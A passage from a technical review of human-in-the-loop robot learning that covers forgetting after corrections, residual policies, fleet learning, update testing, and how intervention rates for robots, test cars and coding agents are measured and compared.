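where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the old behaviour is to each direction of change. Halving the change cuts the damage to a quarter, and a change in a direction that the old tasks don't depend on does no harm. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sensitivity in the directions favoured by new tasks averaged 0.02 for the large model OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for a small network. Large models therefore have more room for new skills.

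They can still forget badly. Karli and Fitzgerald (2026), in *RECALL*, started with a vision-language-action model that succeeded 59.8% of the time on ten simulated tasks. They collected expert recoveries on five of the tasks, each starting where a detector predicted that the robot needed help. They then compared several ways of training on the recoveries:

| Training data and method | All ten tasks | Five corrected tasks | Five other tasks |
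|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Recoveries alone | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recoveries alone, very small updates | 62.8% | 34.4% | 91.2% |
| The same, with a penalty on changing important weights | 61.4% | 32.0% | 90.8% |
| Recoveries and old data from the corrected tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| Recoveries and old data from all ten tasks | 68.6% | 47.2% | 90.0% |
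| Recoveries and all old data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

Training on recoveries alone worsened performance on tasks where nobody had corrected the agent, and it almost eliminated success on tasks where experts had. One likely reason is that the recoveries begin partway through a task, so they contain few examples of how to start one.

### Mixing old and new data

Mixing old data into the training continues to train the policy on its earlier skills, so the old data have to cover every skill worth keeping. When Karli and Fitzgerald included old data only from the corrected tasks, success on the other five tasks fell to 83.6%.

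The weight penalty in the table, called elastic weight consolidation, works without any old data in the training batches. It adds a cost for moving each weight $\theta_j$ away from its starting value $\theta_{0,j}$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda \sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_{0,j})^2$$

Here $F_j$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on that weight, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the run shown, the policy kept its old skills but did no better on the corrected tasks than before training.

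The table probably overstates the advantage of mixing. The mixed run that scored 72.4% also recalculated the ranges used to scale sensor readings and movements, whereas the runs on recoveries alone kept the old ranges. With the old ranges, mixing in all the old data gave 61.6%, about the same as very small updates. Mixing clearly prevented the collapse, but its advantage over very small updates depends on recalculating the ranges.

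### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers can also limit how far the policy's behaviour moves from that of an earlier version. Wang and colleagues train towards a policy of the form

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\bigl(Q(s,a)/\lambda\bigr)$$

where $Q$ is the critic's value for an action and $\lambda$ now sets how strongly the old policy holds the new one back. Suppose the old policy carries the mug along a low path 90% of the time and a high path 10% of the time, and the critic gives these paths values of 0.3 and 0.8. With $\lambda = 1$, the new policy takes the high path 15% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it does so 94% of the time.

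*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the performance of Video PreTraining, an agent that learned Minecraft from videos, improved at first and then collapsed after researchers removed a similar limit. They attributed the collapse to forgetting. But the limit also makes the agent slower to learn unfamiliar corrections. If the old policy never takes the high path, the formula leaves that path's probability at zero, no matter how high a value the critic assigns it.

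Some reinforcement learning has a milder limit built in. Hu and colleagues trained vision-language-action models on one simulated task after another, without using data from earlier tasks. The average loss on earlier tasks was below 2 percentage points, and forgetting remained low in a sequence of 30 tasks. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns an addition made from two thin matrices:

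$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an addition of rank 32 has only 1.6% as many trainable numbers.

On one set of tasks, forgetting rose from 0.3 to 40.9 points when Hu and colleagues trained all the weights, and to 78.7 points when they replaced reinforcement learning with copying demonstrations. They argue that copying causes more forgetting because it raises the probability of a recorded action even if the old policy would almost never have taken it. Their form of reinforcement learning only adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy itself tries, so the policy's behaviour shifts gradually.

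This protection may not extend to human corrections, which the experiments did not include. Operators take over because the policy is unlikely to do the right thing, so their corrections often resemble the demonstrations that caused the most forgetting.

RECAP, which trains on actions labelled as better or worse than usual, instead starts each round from the pretrained model, so damage to the weights in one round can't carry over to the next. The developers have to keep the data from earlier rounds and train on it again, so any bad corrections in it will also affect the new version.

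### Learning a small residual

A more cautious approach is to freeze the whole policy and train a second, smaller network to adjust its actions:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \lambda\,a_t^{\text{res}}$$

The frozen base policy proposes the action $a_t^{\text{base}}$. The residual network takes this proposal as one of its inputs and outputs the adjustment $a_t^{\text{res}}$. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, limits the size of the adjustment. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz et al., 2026) omits this factor, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. If its base policy would lower the mug by 1.0 cm and the operator instead raises it by 0.4 cm, the residual network learns to output +1.4 cm in that situation.

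An untrained residual network would add arbitrary movements to a policy that already works. To prevent this, Iavorskaia and colleagues set the weights and biases of the network's last layer to zero, so that it initially outputs zero and the robot behaves as it did before. The earlier layers keep their random starting values. On an easy peg-insertion task, training took 8 minutes with this zero start and 16 without it, and success reached 100% either way.

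The training combines reinforcement learning with copying the operator's adjustments, and it slightly penalizes the three actions before the operator takes over. After 30 minutes, success on the easy task was only 20% without the copying and 92% without the penalty.

The table shows final success on all five tasks. The base policy and Res-HIL used 20 demonstrations, and Res-HIL then trained for up to 20 minutes on the easy peg task and 45 minutes on each of the others.

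| Task | Base policy | Base policy with 100 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | Res-HIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, easy | 36% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg insertion, hard | 28% | 60% | 94% | 96% |
| Fitting a vent lid | 44% | 80% | 84% | 100% |
| Cable routing, two cameras | 46% | 80% | 0% | 88% |
| Cable routing, three cameras | 70% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

These results are fairly well supported, since the researchers repeated each training run three times and tested each policy from 50 starting positions. The advantage over HIL-SERL, which trains a whole policy, is clearest on the longer cable tasks.

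A robot can still get worse when its base policy is frozen. A simpler residual method without the zero start, the copying or the penalty performed worse than the 20-demonstration base policy on every task and scored 0% on both cable tasks. But because the base policy's weights don't change, engineers can restore its original behavior by switching the residual off.

In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) use the factor $\lambda$ to keep adjustments small. During an intervention, the operator's input temporarily replaces the residual and is added to the base policy's action. They tested the method on three tasks with an aviation plug: moving it, standing it upright and inserting it into a socket. Two base policies succeeded 50–80% of the time, and success rose above 90% after 40 to 90 minutes of training. On the insertion task, an hour of training caused 2 emergency stops with an operator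 and 15 without one. The adjusted policies also did better than the base policies when the plug started at other angles.

A small residual, like the pushes that Kwon and colleagues added to a policy's movements, may be unable to redirect a robot that reaches for the wrong mug. Both papers also train a separate residual for each task and do not test its effect on other tasks, so a household robot would need a way to choose which one to use.

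### One shared policy for a fleet

Wang and colleagues' Learning While Deploying, released in May 2026, combines several of these protections while updating a single policy for eight tasks. Each training batch contains roughly equal amounts of old and new data. During deployment, training changes only the part of the model that generates movements and freezes the part that processes images and language. It also limits how far the new policy can depart from the starting one.

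| Method | All eight tasks | Four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations only | 76% | 68% |
| HG-DAgger | 85% | 73% |
| RECAP, adapted to eight tasks | 85% | 77% |
| Learning While Deploying, before deployment | 88% | 79% |
| Learning While Deploying, after four hours | 95% | 91% |

On the four long tasks, evaluators gave each step a full point, half a point for a minor flaw or one retry, or no points. The 95% is therefore not the share of tasks completed, and a robot could score 90% at brewing tea without ever completing a flawless run.

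Operators stepped in when they judged an attempt needed correction. The software stored their actions as ordinary experience, with the same final reward as the rest of the attempt. Wang and colleagues do not report how much of the roughly 60 robot-hours of new data came from people, and they did not test a version without interventions, so the effect of the corrections is unknown. The 652 hours of data from before deployment included 337 hours of human demonstrations and 188 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail.

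### Learning without further corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes fleets of up to 96 robots that improved without new demonstrations or takeovers. People labelled each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and monitored safety. When a robot failed, the software took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched other robots' successful attempts for similar moments. Imitation training then used the actions around those moments more often.

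The final policies succeeded in 93.3–99.2% of attempts on five tasks. Each policy made 120 test attempts on two robots that had not contributed training data. Only the phone-packaging task used all 96 robots, and its success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

The robots still depended on earlier human corrections. Average success was 36.3% after demonstrations alone and 81.0% after the robots learned from operators' interventions. Learning from the fleet's own attempts then raised the average to 97.3%. These results suggest that a fleet can make the final improvements itself once people have brought it to a good level.

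A large fleet also has a better chance of solving a rare problem by luck. The 96 robots completed 9,834 attempts in one day. If an unusual situation arises once in 1,000 attempts, they would meet it about ten times. If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one robot succeeds and provides an example to copy is 40%. If the policy can never succeed in that situation, more robots won't help, and a person has to show them what to do.

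With eight robots, training reduced success on phone packaging and stool assembly to below the starting level. With 16 robots, success on phone packaging reached 86.7%. When the researchers removed the search for similar moments, it reached only 64.2%, 15 points below the starting policy, even though the training copied only successful attempts.

### Testing an update before release

An update can make a good policy worse even when all its training data look useful. In Learning While Deploying, the robots receive a new version of the policy every 50 training steps, and the published procedure includes no separate test before release. Retzlaff and colleagues propose a life cycle with an evaluation phase before deployment. They recommend testing unusual cases and longer runs, because an agent trained on ten consecutive tasks may complete those ten and then start to fail.

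The mug robot's tests should begin with its old tasks, including those that nobody corrected. The results should be reported task by task, because a serious loss on one task may not show in the average. If scores on nine tasks rise by 5 points and the score on the tenth falls by 40, the average still rises by half a point.

The robot should then retry the situation that prompted the correction, this time without an operator's help. If it succeeds, it should also try variations, such as a taller mug, a different angle or a half-open door, because success on the original case alone may mean that it has memorised one movement. Tests on another robot of the same model can show whether the update depends on the quirks of a single machine.

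These tests need more attempts than developers might expect. If a robot succeeds in 20 attempts out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 60 successes out of 60, the upper limit is about 5%. Testing ten tasks 60 times each, at three minutes per attempt, would take one robot 30 hours, or 16 robots just under two hours.

The final test should also use attempts that were not used to choose which version to release. Karli and Fitzgerald test several saved versions of each policy and report the best score from those tests, which tends to be better than the same version would get on new attempts.

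Passing these tests shows only that the robot has its skills on the day of release. None of the studies above tested whether robots retain human corrections over the long term. Karli and Fitzgerald measured forgetting after one update, Hu and colleagues ran their sequence of 30 tasks in simulation, and the fleet studies followed robots for only hours. Until someone runs a longer study, developers will have to repeat the old tests after every update, including those for corrections made many versions ago, and keep an earlier version ready in case the robot fails.

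## Measuring how often people intervene

To check whether an update has made a robot need less help, developers usually track how often people step in. The result depends on whether they count takeovers or the total time people spend in control. An operator who takes over 24 times for two seconds each controls the robot for as long as one who takes over once for 48 seconds, but the first operator's session is far more disrupted.

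### Counting the same session in different ways

The most common measure in robot research is the share of time steps under human control. If $h_t$ is 1 when a person controls step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the share over $N$ steps is

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} h_t$$

In TIDE's screwdriver-bit task, Gu and colleagues recorded 38,839 steps over 41 successful attempts, and people controlled 1,432 of them. That is 3.69%. At 30 steps per second, it comes to about 48 seconds in 21.6 minutes. Many different sessions could produce this share, as two invented ones show:

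| Measure | 24 takeovers of 2 seconds | One takeover of 48 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps under human control | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Interventions per attempt | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Interventions per hour | 67 | 2.8 |
| Running time per intervention | 54 seconds | 21.6 minutes |
| Control switches | 48 | 2 |

If a switch takes five seconds, LazyDAgger's burden formula gives 288 seconds for the first session and 58 for the second. The length of a takeover also matters for training, because a takeover shorter than 50 steps gives TIDE no human chunks. One takeover of 35 steps in each of the 41 attempts would produce about the same 3.69% but no human chunks.

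Counts per attempt, hour or mile have the opposite weakness, because a slight nudge and a long rescue each count as one intervention. They also depend on how difficult the attempt, hour or mile was. The average time between interventions is the inverse of the hourly rate, and it doesn't show whether interventions were clustered. Ten interventions in ten hours could mean one every hour, or all ten in the hour after someone knocked the camera.

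The share of steps in which a person intervenes can be calculated in two ways. Gu and colleagues pool the steps of several attempts, while Luo and colleagues, in the ReF-HIL experiments, calculate the share for each attempt and then average the shares. Suppose a robot completes nine 20-second attempts alone, then needs 90 seconds of help in a 180-second attempt. The pooled share is 90 seconds out of 360, or 25%. The average share is 5%, because nine attempts have a share of 0% and one has a share of 50%.

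Researchers also choose which attempts to include. TIDE discards failed attempts, so its 3.69% leaves out any help the operator gave in them.

**Performance gained per unit of human effort** is the measure closest to what a developer pays for. If success rises from $S_0$ to $S_1$ after $H$ hours of human work, it is

$$\frac{S_1 - S_0}{H}$$

A rise from 30% to 80% after five hours is 10 percentage points per hour. The difficulty is defining $H$. If only time at the controls counts, the new demonstrations that Gu and colleagues compared with TIDE would require about 27 times as much human effort for the bit task as TIDE's 48 seconds. But TIDE's operator also had to watch the robot for the other 21 minutes. If watching counts as work, the two methods require about the same effort.

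### What a small number of interventions can prove

A robot that has run for 20 hours without an intervention may still need one fairly often. If interventions happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

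If a robot runs for 20 hours without an intervention, the 95% upper confidence bound on its intervention rate is about 0.15 per hour, or slightly more than one intervention in an eight-hour shift. To show at the same confidence level that the rate is below one per 100 hours, the robot would have to run for about 300 hours without an intervention.

When interventions are few, a drop in their number is weak evidence of improvement. Suppose a robot needs 20 interventions one week and 10 the next, over the same number of hours. If the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time. With 10 interventions in 20 hours, the measured rate is 0.5 per hour, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 0.92.

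Interventions are often not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than these formulas give. For example, a worn gripper can cause repeated interventions all afternoon. A developer can account for this by comparing days or attempts instead of treating each intervention as separate evidence.

### How many agents one person can supervise

The intervention rate alone doesn't determine how many operators a fleet needs. If $n$ agents each make $\lambda$ requests per hour and each request takes $s$ hours of a person's time, the work adds up to

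$$\text{operators needed} = n\,\lambda\,s$$

If ten agents each make two requests an hour and each request takes three minutes, they need $10 \times 2 \times 0.05 = 1$ hour of operator time per hour. This would occupy one operator fully, provided that each request arrives just as the last one ends.

Requests for help arrive at irregular intervals, so Yu and colleagues use a queue in ARMADA, where the next free operator takes the oldest request. A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the delay. Suppose one operator supervises robots that work for an average of 30 minutes before needing help, which takes an average of three minutes. Both times vary randomly, and a robot stands still while it waits. With five robots, the average wait is 1.4 minutes. With ten, it is 5.2 minutes, and the robots are stopped about a fifth of the time. The operator is still free 21% of the time, because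 stopped robots make no new requests.

A five-minute wait for help may be acceptable for a robot stuck in front of a cupboard, but it would be too long for one about to drop a mug. The number of robots per operator therefore also depends on whether the robots can wait safely.

### When the rate falls but the agent hasn't improved

When the intervention rate falls, the first thing to check is whether the work has become easier. Suppose the mug robot needs one intervention per hour with empty mugs and five with full ones. If it spends half its time on full mugs, the overall rate is 3 per hour. If that share drops to a tenth, the overall rate falls to 1.4 with the same policy. Measuring empty and full mugs separately would show that neither rate had changed.

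Operators can also intervene less often as they tire. The best evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which in its older default setting asked the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A log of rejected commands would therefore contain fewer interventions late in a session, even though the commands were just as dangerous. The drop is large, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and they were not working on their own projects.

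On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began replacing users' approval of each action with an automated check for new sessions on several of its plans. When the check blocks a risky action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. The software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Approval requests should fall sharply after such a change, even if the agent proposes the same commands.

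ARMADA's results show that these effects can be hard to separate. Over three rounds of testing, with further training between them, its human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points. The rate for Sirius, which relies on constant human monitoring, fell by 8.8 points. Both systems learned by imitation. The more than twofold reduction that Yu and colleagues report for ARMADA compared with Sirius refers to the size of the fall, not the final rate. ARMADA started from a higher rate because its rewinding required more human work. If the starting rates had been 60% and 35%, for example, ARMADA would have finished at 36.7% and Sirius at 26.2%, so Sirius would still have needed less help.

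Yu and colleagues also reset the threshold of ARMADA's failure detector in every round, using 30 attempts before each set of 30 test attempts. A lower intervention rate could therefore come from a better policy, a less sensitive detector or both. But the success rate rose by 25.9% on average, more than four times as much as with Sirius, so a better policy more likely explains most of the fall in interventions.

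In another experiment by Yu and colleagues, an operator spent more than twice as much time intervening with three robots working in parallel as with one, over the same 20-minute periods. The researchers treat this as an advantage because it produced more corrections for training, but someone running a warehouse would see it as a drawback.

### Why tests without help are also needed

A robot can fail without anyone stepping in, so an intervention rate of zero doesn't mean that it always succeeds. When ReF-HIL reached 90% success on its two-cable task, the intervention rate was zero. Both figures covered the last 20 attempts, so two of those attempts failed without the operator intervening.

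Rescues can also make a robot look more capable than it is. Gu and colleagues therefore describe their intervention rate as a measure of the supervisor's burden, and test the robot's own ability separately. They also warn that the fall in interventions during the bit session is not enough by itself to distinguish learning from other changes over time. Luo and colleagues tested each final ReF-HIL policy in three batches of 20 unassisted attempts.

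Unassisted tests need the same starting positions and time limits for each version of the policy. If a failure could hurt someone, the operator has to stay ready to intervene. The closest substitute for an unassisted test is then to let the operator step in only to prevent harm, and to count every attempt in which they do so as a failure.

### Company figures from robots at work

Robots in businesses face more varied conditions than those in a laboratory, but published intervention rates usually come from the companies themselves. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) includes results written by two of the company's customers. One of them, Ultra, which builds robots that package online orders, reported a full shift at 96.4% autonomy with the model π0.6. If this is a share of time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. One shift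 is weak evidence of the rate over a month, especially when the company chose which shift to report.

The other customer, Weave, runs laundry-folding robots with remote staff who step in when needed to get a presentable fold. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the model's pretraining, interventions per full load fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. These figures are more informative than those from a single shift because they compare two versions of the same model on the same kind of work. The number of interventions can still vary with how many awkward garments are in a load and how strict the remote worker is about what counts as presentable.

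All these results came from models fine-tuned by imitation, so they are not evidence about π*0.6, the version trained with RECAP.

### Test cars in California

California has collected the best-known public record of interventions in self-driving cars. Since 2014, it has required companies that test these cars on public roads to report disengagements, in which a safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The cars covered more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 30, 2025, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). That was about twice the 4,498,066 miles reported for the previous year in the DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). The statewide count of disengagements could therefore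 have doubled without any change in the rate per mile.

The campaign group Consumer Watchdog compiled the latest DMV data by company. Three of its totals give these rates:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

These figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, so its true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles, though even the low end is well above Waymo's figure. The more serious problem is that the companies drive their miles under different conditions. A company will have more disengagements if it tests new software on difficult streets than if it repeats a familiar route, and more if it tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt than if it tells them to wait.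 Nuro's figure fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, which could reflect worse software, harder tests or more cautious drivers. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

The reports also leave out driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer a commercial service. Waymo reports 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025. This total is cumulative, so it can't be compared directly with one year of California tests, but it shows that a company's test record may cover only a small part of its driving.

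### California's new rules and remote help

California has now dropped disengagement reports because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The old rule covered any deactivation of self-driving mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Under the new rule, a test driver's takeover counts only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The number of reported takeovers will probably fall for this reason alone, so the new counts are not comparable with the old ones.

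The narrower definition lets a driver take over early, as a precaution, without making the company's record look worse. But it may miss some of the failures that matter most in this field. If a car with no faulty parts confidently chooses the wrong lane, the takeover might count only if the company considers that choice a degradation of the system.

The state approved the change in April 2026, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. Companies must now also report miles driven, collisions, hard braking and immobilizations (driverless cars getting stuck). The proposal counted braking as hard if the car slowed at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and lost at least 3 metres per second of speed, on roads with limits of 35 miles per hour or more. This measure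 doesn't depend on a safety driver's judgement. Monthly reporting starts on August 26 and the first quarterly reports are due by September 30, according to instructions from the California DMV (2026).

A car with nobody at the wheel can still receive human help. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, while a remote driver does some or all of the driving. The new rules set training and qualification standards for both. But neither the DMV's summary of the new safety data nor Waymo's mileage total includes the number of requests for remote assistance, so neither source gives an intervention rate for driverless service.

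The number of remote staff would be a poor measure of how often people intervene. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes one minute. The fleet makes 200 requests an hour, but they add up to only about 3.3 people's worth of work. A company could therefore truthfully report a very small remote team even if its staff intervened often. To judge how much the cars depend on people, outsiders would need the number of requests per mile, their length and the kind of help given.

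### Interruptions of coding agents

Coding agents provide much larger samples. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how often users interrupt Claude Code during a turn. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

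Experienced users also let Claude run without manual approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, a higher interruption rate reflects a different way of supervising rather than a worse agent. The study could not rule out that experienced users also give Claude harder tasks.

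Turn length further complicates the comparison. If every turn lasted 45 seconds, interrupting 5% of them would mean one interruption every 15 minutes of work. If experienced users' turns lasted 90 seconds, interrupting 9% would mean one about every 17 minutes. The rate per turn would have nearly doubled while the rate per hour fell slightly.

When Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, at least 19% had little to do with the agent's errors. In these cases, the user already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). In another 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers and found that they mainly stepped in when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task.

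Counting corrections made after the agent has finished raises the measured rate of intervention about tenfold. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In 45.7% of turns, they corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after the agent had finished. Under the definition used here, only the interruptions are clearly interventions, because the agent was still running. But a programmer who waits 20 seconds for the agent to finish and then corrects it has done much the same thing.

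The two studies also differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with questions in about 3% of turns. The users in their study were early adopters who work on open-source software, so the difference may be due to the people and their tasks.

Over the eight months of data, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%, but the interruption rate stayed stable. Programmers apparently let agents write more of the code without supervising each turn any less.

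### Separating the agent's effect from everything else

Anthropic also reports that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Success on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the agent was probably improving. But the staff were also gaining experience and choosing their own tasks, and the product was changing, so the trend doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

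A randomised trial can separate the effect of a change to the agent from other influences on how often people intervene, such as harder tasks or tired engineers, because those affect both groups alike. *Wink* (2026) describes a system at Meta that monitors a coding agent in the background. When it detects a problem, such as the agent repeatedly reading the same file, it adds written guidance to the agent's input without showing it to the user. For 15 days, Meta split its live traffic equally between agents with and without this system. Engineers intervened 4.2% less per session when it was on. If the system had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

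The effect is small. At 3.3 interventions per session, it would prevent about one intervention every seven sessions. This figure may understate the benefit, because the guidance sometimes led an agent that had strayed from its task to stop and ask the user, which adds to the user's work for a good reason.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These figures differ in what they divide by, what they leave out and how the agent learned:

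| System | Rate measured per | Left out of the figure | Role of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIDE | Control step, pooled | Failed attempts and time spent watching | None |
| ReF-HIL | Control step, averaged by attempt | Time spent watching | Main training method |
| Ultra's packing robots | One shift | All other shifts | None in the version reported |
| California test cars | Mile | Driving under deployment permits | Not given in the DMV's announcement |
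| Claude Code | Turn | Corrections after a turn ends | One part of the model's training, with no separate estimate of its effect |

Converting the rates to the same unit wouldn't make them comparable. A packing robot had 96.4% autonomy and a TIDE robot had 96.3%, but the packing robot was filling real orders with remote staff on call, while the TIDE robot was repeating a single task with an operator standing by to collect training data. A company can also lower its intervention rate by accepting only easy work or by telling its operators to wait longer before stepping in.

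The table also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning reduces the need for help, because the one robot trained mainly that way did different tasks from the others. Testing this would require a comparison where only the training changes and the tasks, operators and gate stay the same. ReF-HIL's tests against HG-DAgger come close because they used the same robot and tasks, and ReF-HIL generally needed less human control.

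## Measuring how good interventions are

The comparison of ReF-HIL with HG-DAgger shows how much help each robot received, but not whether the help was any good. An operator can take over from a robot that was about to succeed, or take over too late. They can also rescue the mug with a movement that makes the policy worse once it trains on it. Judging an intervention takes four separate questions:

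| Question | In the mug example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Was it needed? | Would the robot have missed the dishwasher door by itself? | How often the robot fails if it continues alone |
| Was it in time? | Could the operator still lift the mug clear? | Time left before help stops working |
| Was the correction good? | Did the operator's movement bring the mug nearer the rack? | Progress towards the goal, compared with the robot's own action |
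| Did learning from it help? | Does the retrained robot clear the door alone? | Unassisted success after training with and without the correction |

### Needed and unnecessary interventions

Deciding when to step in is a classification problem. Suppose an operator supervises 200 runs, 20 of which would fail without help. The operator steps into 24 runs, and 16 of those are among the 20. Precision is the share of interventions that were needed, and recall is the share of would-be failures that the operator caught:

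$$\text{precision} = \frac{16}{24} = 67\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{16}{20} = 80\%$$

The operator missed four failures and interrupted eight runs that would have succeeded. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two figures. The operator judged 188 of the 200 runs correctly, or 94%, but someone who never intervened would have scored 90%. Even 200 runs give only rough estimates of precision and recall, with 95% confidence intervals of about 45% to 84% and 56% to 94%, respectively.

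Under the cost rule for calling an operator, help was worthwhile whenever the robot's chance of breaking the mug was above about 8%. An operator who follows that rule will often intervene in runs that would have gone well without help, so a precision of 67% is not necessarily a fault.

Nobody sees the 20, because once the operator lifts the mug, the recording can't show whether the robot would have hit the door. The only failures on record are the four in runs the operator left alone. Both measures therefore need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the takeover.

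A simulator can supply one. The software saves the full state at the first takeover in each run, including the rest of the current action chunk and any memory the policy has. Later, it restarts the robot from that state several times with no help. If the robot fails in a share $\hat p_k$ of the restarts from takeover $k$, there were $K$ takeovers, and $F$ untouched runs failed, then

$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p_k, \qquad \text{recall} \approx \frac{\sum_k \hat p_k}{\sum_k \hat p_k + F}$$

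In the example, the 24 shares would average 0.67 and add up to 16. With $F$ equal to 4, this gives the same 67% and 80%. The restarts also show which takeovers were close calls, because a robot that fails in three of ten restarts might or might not have failed without the takeover.

On a real robot, people have to put the objects back by hand, which is practical for a mug on a table but hardly for a half-folded shirt. If a failure would do no harm, which rules out cars, the software can instead ignore a random half of the operator's requests to take over. If it ignores 12 requests and the robot then fails in 8 of those cases, the estimated precision is again 67%, though with so few cases the confidence interval runs from 35% to 90%.

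An operator can take over before a failure and still not prevent it. Suppose 14 of the 16 needed takeovers came early enough, the operator's movement worked in 12 of those 14, and one of the eight unnecessary takeovers spoiled a run that would have succeeded. The number of failures then drops from 20 to 9, whereas it would have dropped to 4 if all 16 needed takeovers had worked and the unnecessary ones had done no harm.

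### How eight people supervised a simulated robot

A trained critic can score two actions in the same state without running either, so comparing them takes less work than with restarts. Teegavarapu and colleagues used one to analyse their pilot study, in which eight participants with experience of steering robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks: lifting an object, moving a can and assembling parts. The arm learned with HIL-SERL while the participants watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps. For each task, the researchers separately trained a strong reference policy and a critic to judge the recordings.

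Participants took over after progress had stalled rather than in response to single bad actions. The researchers measured progress as the change in the critic's estimate over the last $k$ steps, $V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k})$, and for every participant it was lower before takeovers than at other times. This may partly reflect the study's protocol, under which participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress.

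Participants' corrections were worse than their timing might suggest. The researchers scored an action by how long the task would take after it, relative to the best action available:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps to the goal implied by the critic's value, and $a^*$ is the reference policy's action. The reference policy scores 1 by definition. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. Because the score is a ratio, the same number of wasted steps raises it more near the goal. A movement that wastes four steps scores 3 when the goal is two steps away and 1.1 when it is 40 steps away.

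A second measure scores a whole takeover by the robot's progress toward success per step of human control. If 40 steps of control bring the robot from 60 steps away from success to 30, the score is 30/40, or 0.75. A perfect operator would score about 1. In the study, 83% of takeovers scored below 1, and 30% left the robot further from success. The human action had a higher value than the robot's own in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, compared with 50% expected by chance. The corrections helped on balance, but any single one was weak evidence of what the robot should have done.

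People also tended to solve the task differently from the robot. By the end of training, the robot's policy and the participants both succeeded about 70–80% of the time, yet the critic scored the policy's actions at least as high as the participants' actions in the same states. The researchers attribute these scores to the difference in strategy.

That explanation also weakens the finding on quality. The critic learned alongside one way of doing the task, so it may undervalue a good grasp from a different side. Demonstrations are subject to the same bias but still scored much better than corrections, which suggests that the gap is real, though its size is uncertain.

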